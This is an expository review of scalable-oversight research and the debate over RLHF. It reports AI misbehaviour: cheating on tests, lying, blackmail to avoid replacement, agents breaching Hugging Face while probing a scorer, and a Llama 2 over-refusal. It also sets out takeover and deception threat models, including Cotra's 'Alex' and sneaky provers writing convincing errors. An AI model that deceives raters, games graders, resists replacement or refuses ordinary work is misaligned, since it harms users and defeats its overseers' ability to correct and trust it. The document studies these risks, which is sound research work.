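Researchers call this field scalable oversight because its methods are meant to keep working when models outperform the people supervising them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production. The public evidence therefore comes almost entirely from experiments on raters.

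### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question a chat model freely instead of reading finished critiques. They chose tasks on which the model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so they could use expert answers to judge how well non-experts worked with the model. People answered four-option multiple-choice questions, some from specialized exams and others about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each story question.

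| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers, earlier estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, mainly because they checked its answers. Some asked it to quote the relevant passage and then looked the quotation up in the story. Others asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that inconsistent answers would show. These strategies work with an unreliable assistant because people can check a quotation or notice a contradiction even when they can't judge the answer itself.

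The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had scored 84% or 89% alone, better than the model. Excluding them was reasonable because the experiment required people who needed help, but it makes the help look more useful than it would be for raters in general. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters often can't.

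Participants also became slightly overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Answers with 99% confidence in the weighted vote were right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they lacked the knowledge to check. Nobody had trained the model to defend a particular wrong answer, but RLHF may train a model to do so when raters find that answer convincing.

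### When raters trust the assistant too much

An AI assistant can also make people's judgments worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. Its AI fact-checker searched the web, selected evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences (14.6%) where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

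The researchers then gave separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output for these uncertain sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong, so overall they gained little or nothing. Showing people an argument for each verdict made no clear difference, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

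*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports similar signs of over-trust in a study of a wider range of tasks, such as recognizing deceptive answers and unsafe plans. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Some people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. These appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that people wouldn't simply pick its favourite. Others worked with Gemini, which divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

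| Form of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less likely to be right where Sonnet was wrong. Without help, they could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items. With its three candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks.

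Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences, because the comparison was observational. The assistants also lacked web search on two datasets where the comparison models had it, so some of the loss may be due to poor advice. Still, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the fact-checker's verdict.

Over-trust is especially harmful in RLHF because it makes raters' errors more alike. If raters all follow the same assistant, its mistakes become the majority view, and collecting more labels won't correct them.

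Developers can avoid this by collecting human and AI judgments separately and combining them afterwards, but they may gain little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining them improved on AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets and methods for choosing between the two judgments. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than using only the better source.

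### More time, practice and expertise

Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and people with more time might have accepted fewer wrong answers. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, which used reading questions from the same dataset, four readers voting together without help were right only 50% of the time in five minutes. Readers without a time limit in an earlier study reached 93.5%, but the people and conditions were different, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. The excluded reader scored 89% alone in five minutes, which suggests that individual ability can matter as much as time.

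Generous time limits don't guarantee good judgments either. People reviewing summaries for Saunders and colleagues had unlimited time, but without help they found only 27% of the planted faults. The contractors who reviewed code for about 50 minutes missed many inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because they made fewer comments than the models. Some contractors also lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some bugs were hard to find. More time helps people who stopped too soon, but not those who wouldn't recognize the bug. Neither study varied time or expertise directly, and McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely have beaten their models.

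Raters may become more accurate with practice. When Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters in several waves, accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. This made one practised rater slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five or six ratings per sentence in the first wave. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to practise, and less accurate raters may have dropped out. Raters also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave to 13 in the last, averaged over groups with and without help, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on each sentence.

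Practice also changed how the fact-checker's help affected raters. In the last wave, search results and evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made it significantly worse. The study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%, came from combining the fact-checker with raters who saw its evidence. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first wave, so practice may account for some of the two-point difference. Developers would need to keep testing whether their raters still benefit from help that worked earlier.

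Careful judgments cost more, so the same budget buys fewer of them. The trade may still be worthwhile, because extra comparisons have steeply diminishing returns. In the earlier example based on Aouad and colleagues' formula, collecting a tenth as many comparisons lowers the limit on the achievable gain by only about 16%, and a developer could then spend ten times as long on each one. The formula leaves out rater error, so it doesn't estimate how much better labels would help, but it suggests that the loss from having fewer would be modest.

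### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also change the answers instead of helping the raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4 model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

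To prevent this, the researchers trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover wrote solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.
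3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Suppose the verifier rates a solution 0.8 points above the average for that problem. In the helpful role, the prover earns 0.8 if the answer is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it loses 0.8 if the answer is correct and earns 0.8 if it is wrong. Any solution rated below average earns −1 in both roles. The prover is therefore rewarded for a convincing wrong answer only in the sneaky role, and such answers get harder to produce as the verifier learns from earlier ones.

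Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were about as easy to check as the model's original solutions, and many more of them were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues think developers might avoid some of this loss by letting one model solve the problem in any style and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

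Training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to check, which is encouraging. But the method needs problems with known answers, and developers mostly use human raters on problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope the clarity might carry over to problems that can't be checked this way, but they tested only one fairly easy dataset. Contractors also found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to judge, though this was in a pilot study with design flaws. Such solutions could help train raters or critics, but they also show that a model can learn to write more convincing errors when it is rewarded for them.

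### Who checks the critic?

Opponents of RLHF can object that assisted rating only moves the problem from judging answers to judging critiques. If people can't reliably judge an answer, they may not be able to judge a critique of it either. A critic model trained on their approval could then learn to sound convincing, just as the original model might. Adding another model to check the critic would raise the same question.

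Some evidence supports this worry. In the summarization study by Saunders and colleagues, people agreed on which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, the same rate as for the summaries themselves, so the critiques don't seem to have been easier to judge. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary faulty code, but agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

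CriticGPT's success therefore depended on more than human approval. Its raters knew where at least one bug was, so a critic couldn't easily win by writing confidently about something else. Planting bugs is a practical way to limit the regress, but a critic trained this way learns to find the mistakes that people think of planting, which may differ from a model's natural mistakes. Without the search for longer critiques, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

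Kirchner and colleagues tested something close to the feared case by rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. They retrained the verifier after every round using the correct answers. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but human judges' accuracy did not change significantly. This was another flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that training for convincingness fails to help people, and it doesn't show that such training misleads them.

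A critic can also miss the same errors as the model it criticizes. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same pretrained model, so a misconception learned in pretraining could affect both a program and its review. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a similar prover can more easily reproduce the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

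Using a model from another company may not be enough. Shi and colleagues measured how far judges' errors overlap, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and people. People were no more accurate than the models, but they were more likely to be right where a model was wrong. A developer would lose some of this protection against a model's errors by replacing raters with a second model, or if the raters simply agreed with their assistant.

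### Naming one fault and avoiding them all

The best reply to the regress objection is that recognizing an error is usually easier than avoiding one, since a critic needs to point out only one mistake in work that the writer had to get entirely right. If a model writes a 200-line program and gets each line right 99.5% of the time, the whole program will be right only about 37% of the time. Finding the wrong line may take skill, but if a critic claims that the program crashes on an empty list, the rater can run it on an empty list and see whether the claim is true, however convincing the critique sounds.

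Saunders and colleagues' results on scale fit this reply. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved even faster. The researchers see no strong reason to think this trend must continue, and they don't know whether it would hold if the models had been trained with reinforcement learning to write both the summaries and the critiques.

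Critiques help with faults that a rater can confirm with a quick test, but they help much less when the critic finds nothing. An example that crashes a program proves that the program is faulty, but a critic that reports no bugs may have missed one. Raters who have come to rely on the critic may then approve an answer more readily than they would have alone.

Some faults also can't be pinned to one place. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can spread across many lines and be difficult to explain. An article can mislead through what it emphasizes even if every sentence is true. Checking a criticism can also be as hard as judging the original answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of evaluating a plan to solve climate change, which may raise complex economic questions whose answers may depend on predictions about the climate. On matters of taste, any answer may draw criticism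 from someone.

False criticisms can also take a long time to refute. A critic can claim in one sentence that a function in an obscure library is unsafe, and the rater may need half an hour with the documentation to learn that it's safe. If raters usually accept such claims to save time, training on their approval will reward the critic for making more of them.

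## Is human-feedback training adequate for current models, and would it be for more capable ones?

People who call RLHF adequate can mean that it makes assistants more useful, that it keeps them acceptably safe in everyday use, or that it would still keep them safe if they outperformed the people who rate them. Several of its best-known critics agree that it makes assistants useful, and mainly doubt that it would work for models more capable than their raters. Its defenders often defend current training as a whole, of which human comparisons are only one part.

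### Does it make assistants more useful?

Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF defends the method's usefulness without denying its flaws. It describes overoptimization as "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward comes from a learned model, which can only approximate what people want. Lambert treats this as an engineering problem that developers can manage with ensembles, larger policies or different optimizers. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of the accompanying course, names the KL penalty as the main lever in practice. (The textbook says a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit.)

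The best evidence of usefulness comes from tests that don't depend on anyone's approval. According to the lecture, the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, improved its mathematics and programming as well as its conversation. But Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that DPO lowered the Chinese models' benchmark scores while improving their human ratings. Some preference stages, such as Olmo 3's, use comparisons that come mostly from other models, so gains from preference training aren't always gains from human feedback.

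Popularity with raters is weaker evidence. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The site had ranked a special version, tuned for its voters, that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The released model later ranked far lower. A clear layout can make the same facts easier to use, so Lambert doesn't conclude that style is worthless.

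### Does it keep them safe enough for everyday use?

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed deployed RLHF models that had revealed private information, made things up, flattered users and complied with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Other models were too cautious. When a user asked how to kill (stop) a Linux process, Llama 2's chat model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals mainly to developers' choices about data and safety, and notes that they have become less common. Any rater can recognize a refusal this silly, so RLHF should be good at correcting this kind of fault.

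Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives more systematic evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was worried about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, for example, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Anthropic's automated audits then showed a large improvement within six months. In these audits, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it will soon be shut down unless it harms people, and a third model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

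A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during it. Anthropic found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness had only a minor effect on the results. He can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models. He also calls the audits very imperfect, and they depend on one model's judgment of another.

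The audits suggest that current training is adequate, but they don't show how much human comparisons contributed. Many earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. To stop this behaviour, Anthropic used some supervised examples and reinforcement-learning prompts, along with synthetic data for reward modelling. The measured rate fell to roughly zero with Sonnet 4.5 and was still roughly zero when Leike wrote in January 2026. A developer who relied only on paid raters' preferences might not have had the same success.

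Results like these have changed some researchers' minds. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored the heavy-tail theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models increasingly do what their developers intend. He cites a test in which a simulated trading agent broke insider-trading rules. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged this and rose to nearly 100% when they clearly encouraged it, which suggests the agent was trying to do what its managers seemed to want. He also sees much less reward hacking than he expected. This is consistent with his theorem, which doesn't establish whether training would find the exploits it describes.

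Garriga-Alonso gives much of the credit to pretraining. He thinks models learn from human writing what people consider good and bad, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. If he is right, even crude human feedback can work well, though less reliably for behaviour that human writing barely covers.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both are informed judgments about AI as a whole rather than measurements of RLHF's effects.

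### What do the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

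In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These explanations don't point to human raters as the cause. Agents that try to work out how a scorer awards points resemble a model that exploits a unit test more than one that flatters a user. Lambert also sees today's reward hacking mostly in training with automatic checks and in agentic tasks, where models exploit graders and tools instead of solving the task.

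The incidents count against the claim that current training as a whole is adequate for agents. They also show the limits of the 2025 audits, which found much less misbehaviour in newer models but couldn't cover everything large groups of agents might do. However, public accounts of what an agent did rarely show which part of its training was responsible. Without comparing versions of the model trained with and without human feedback, nobody can tell whether the feedback made these incidents more or less likely.

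### Which problems could better RLHF solve?

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could reasonably address with better methods, and fundamental ones, which they could fully overcome only by using something that is no longer RLHF. Their survey lists 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones:

| Stage of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
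|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | 6 | 4 | Models can mislead people and so game their evaluations |
| Fitting the reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function can't represent a diverse society |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 | A policy may behave badly in use even if every reward in training was correct |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 | |

The survey calls the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. Raters' careless mistakes, for example, count as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even if they can't eliminate them. The robot hand that blocked its evaluators' view is also a tractable problem, since better views can help. But the survey classes it as a fundamental problem that people can't judge difficult work well even with full information and plenty of time.

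Another fundamental problem is that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose raters always value an ordinary answer at 1 point. They value an unusual answer at 10 points 40% of the time, but overlook its merits the other 60% and value it at 0. The unusual answer has the higher average value, 4 points to 1, yet the ordinary one wins 60% of comparisons. Training on these choices favours the ordinary answer, even though no model has deceived anyone. Developers could ask for scores instead, but people find scores harder to give and agree with one another less when giving them.

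A fundamental problem in this sense needn't make a model unsafe. Casper and colleagues say that better practice can reduce many of these problems, and that other safety measures can compensate for what remains. They recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways. Such layers may be hard to find, because other methods share many of RLHF's problems. A method that replaces paid raters with expert reviewers, for instance, still depends on people noticing what is wrong.

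Lambert and his co-developers could accept nearly all of this and still use RLHF. Lambert's textbook says RLHF can never fully solve overoptimization. The disagreement is about how much the remaining errors matter, which depends on what the model can do. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does little damage in a chatbot, but the same kind of error could do far more in a system that controls money or does research with little supervision.

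### What if models outperform their raters?

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), expects human feedback to deal with the everyday problems that would stop a company from selling a model, such as prejudiced speech or an agent that deletes a whole codebase. Her list of such problems includes encouraging self-harm and extremism, so the GPT-4o update suggests that she was a little too optimistic about everyday safety. She worries about a later stage, in which a company trains a very capable model, called Alex, to do scientific research. Her argument goes roughly like this:

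1. Training makes Alex a skilled planner that understands how its training works and how its raters think.
2. Raters make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than being honest.
3. Training therefore pushes Alex to look safe at all times and to deceive people when that pays.
4. Many copies of Alex later change the world faster than people can follow. Taking control is then the best way to secure high rewards, or to achieve almost any other goal.

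If people catch an early attempt and penalize it, Alex may simply learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training can produce such a capable model, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She finds the assumption about capability plausible and adopts the other two only to show what might happen without special precautions. The argument is therefore weaker for a company that uses audits, studies its models' internal activations and limits what they can do.

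As Turner's argument implies, training can reinforce deception without giving a model the goal of earning reward. Cotra's last step requires Alex to have ambitious goals of some kind, but Alex doesn't have to care about reward. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, assumes similar training but reaches the opposite conclusion about models that pretend to share their developers' goals.

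Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are also much more optimistic. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They point out that developers can observe and adjust every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. They argue that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to remove the plan, because the parts of the network used for it could be used to improve the model's performance instead. Steven Byrnes quotes and criticizes the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

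This is a reasonable argument against secret plans that contribute nothing to the reward. It is much weaker against deception that raters reward, since training would then strengthen whatever produces it. Full access to the network lets developers calculate exactly how to change it to raise the score, but doesn't let them check whether the score is right. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that there is a huge gap between having a model's parameters and understanding them, and that research on closing it has been slow.

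Byrnes also objects that the essay relies heavily on the properties of current language models, which may differ greatly from the most powerful future systems. Belrose says the argument doesn't depend on those properties, as long as developers can still optimize the system's internals directly. The two sides are closer on human feedback than they seem. Byrnes says he might agree that a reward model captures adults' preferences well, but Cotra's argument is compatible with that, because it depends on the raters' own mistakes.

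### One component of a larger plan?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position. He thinks RLHF with unaided raters is what a developer would do without trying very hard, and that it would probably go badly if used to train very powerful AI. Raters can't select for good actions if they don't know which actions are good, and when they are mistaken, they select for deception. Even with perfect feedback, a model might behave well only until it had a chance to seize power.

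But he expects a good plan to include some fine-tuning on an overseer's judgments. Other AI systems would help the overseer, and a separate team would search for situations in which the model behaves badly. He compares RLHF to backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network. Backpropagation will probably be part of any successful plan, but nobody would call it an alignment plan.

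Shlegeris's position is persuasive partly because it claims so little. If "RLHF" covers training on any overseer's judgments, nearly every serious proposal will include it, and the hard part is finding an overseer whose judgments are worth training on. His position does answer critics who would abandon RLHF altogether, since most alternatives also train a model on some score and can also produce one that only looks safe. He adds that RLHF may have a safety advantage over clever prompting, because if it brings out more of what a model can do, developers can get the same useful work from a less capable model.

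### Does greater capability help or hurt?

A more capable model can better understand what people want, so it needs less feedback to learn to tell a helpful answer from an annoying one. It can also better understand what its raters will miss. Both kinds of understanding lead to the same answer as long as people reward what they actually want. But when a rater is wrong, the model may know both the correct answer and the one the rater would score higher, and training rewards it for giving the one with the higher score.

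Both effects can occur together. For example, suppose raters accept 30% of wrong answers to tasks they can check and 80% of wrong answers to tasks they can't. People give the more capable model harder tasks, so raters can check less of its work.

| | Current model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 10% |
| Tasks that raters can check | 90% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accept | 35% | 55% |
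| Answers that are both wrong and accepted | 7% | 5.5% |

Raters approve fewer wrong answers from the more capable model, but they approve most of the mistakes it still makes, so their feedback does little to correct them. If each mistake on the harder work did more than about 1.3 times as much damage, the more capable model would do more harm overall.

There is some evidence for each effect. Anthropic's improved audits and the decline of silly refusals suggest that developers have become better at getting capable models to follow their intentions, although better training data may explain much of this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy didn't exploit its reward model noticeably sooner than a smaller one. But Saunders and colleagues found that people had more trouble criticizing larger models' summaries, and in some other environments, more capable agents exploited their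 rewards more. None of these studies tested models that were better than their evaluators at most of the work.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, stresses this gap in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned". People can still read what these models do and decide whether it is acceptable, so they can find a fault, change the training and check again. But they may not recognise faults in a system smarter than they are. Leike similarly describes present work as alignment "on easy mode".

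The misaligned models found so far have also been fairly easy to catch. According to Hubinger, they often stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning, and researchers could invent situations that brought out the misaligned behaviour. He expects catching them to become harder as models get better at recognizing tests and hiding their aims. He thinks methods that examine a model's internal activity may remain more reliable, because a model that learns to act well during a test doesn't necessarily learn to stop thinking about the test.

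Hubinger still worries most about training for results on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Two years earlier, he had given this kind of training a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophe. A model rewarded for a company's profits over many months might learn to gather money and influence, and might hide its goals from its developers to protect them. The reward could come from a bank balance rather than a rater, so even perfect human feedback elsewhere in training might not prevent the problem.

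### Can developers get help before they need it?

Leike doesn't think people have to solve the superhuman case by themselves. He wants to build a model that is about as good as human researchers at alignment research and that people trust to do it well. People could still understand and check its work, and it could then find ways to align more capable systems. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said one reason to hope this would work is that judging an answer is easier than producing one for many tasks, including alignment research.

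Leike's more recent account is less encouraging about tasks that are hard to judge. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of difficult tasks with no clear measure of success, and made little progress. His team doesn't know why, though it suspects that the tasks it used didn't benefit from more reasoning. He suggests that automated researchers could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating those experiments several times.

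In a comment under Leike's essay, a reader objects that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do all the research, they may all make the same mistake and fail to detect it. Even small decisions, such as which data to plot, require judgment, so people can't oversee the research by checking only a few steps. Repeating an experiment would expose a chance result but not a misleading design whose flaws every copy misses.

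Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple methods for assisting human overseers have worked better than he expected, though developers have put less effort into them than he hoped. But he thinks many methods will start to fail when models are far more capable than people. Hubinger also supports using AI for alignment research, but thinks people may need to solve some of the hard problems themselves. People have to align the automated researcher before they can rely on it, and in a race between companies the automated researcher might not have enough time to finish the work.

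Hubinger therefore wants developers to test their training methods on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The researchers know what is wrong with such a model, so they can tell whether a method fixed the problem or only taught the model to hide it. Developers could then have some evidence that a method works before using it on a model whose behaviour they can't judge. That evidence is weaker if misalignment that arises naturally turns out to differ from the kind researchers create.
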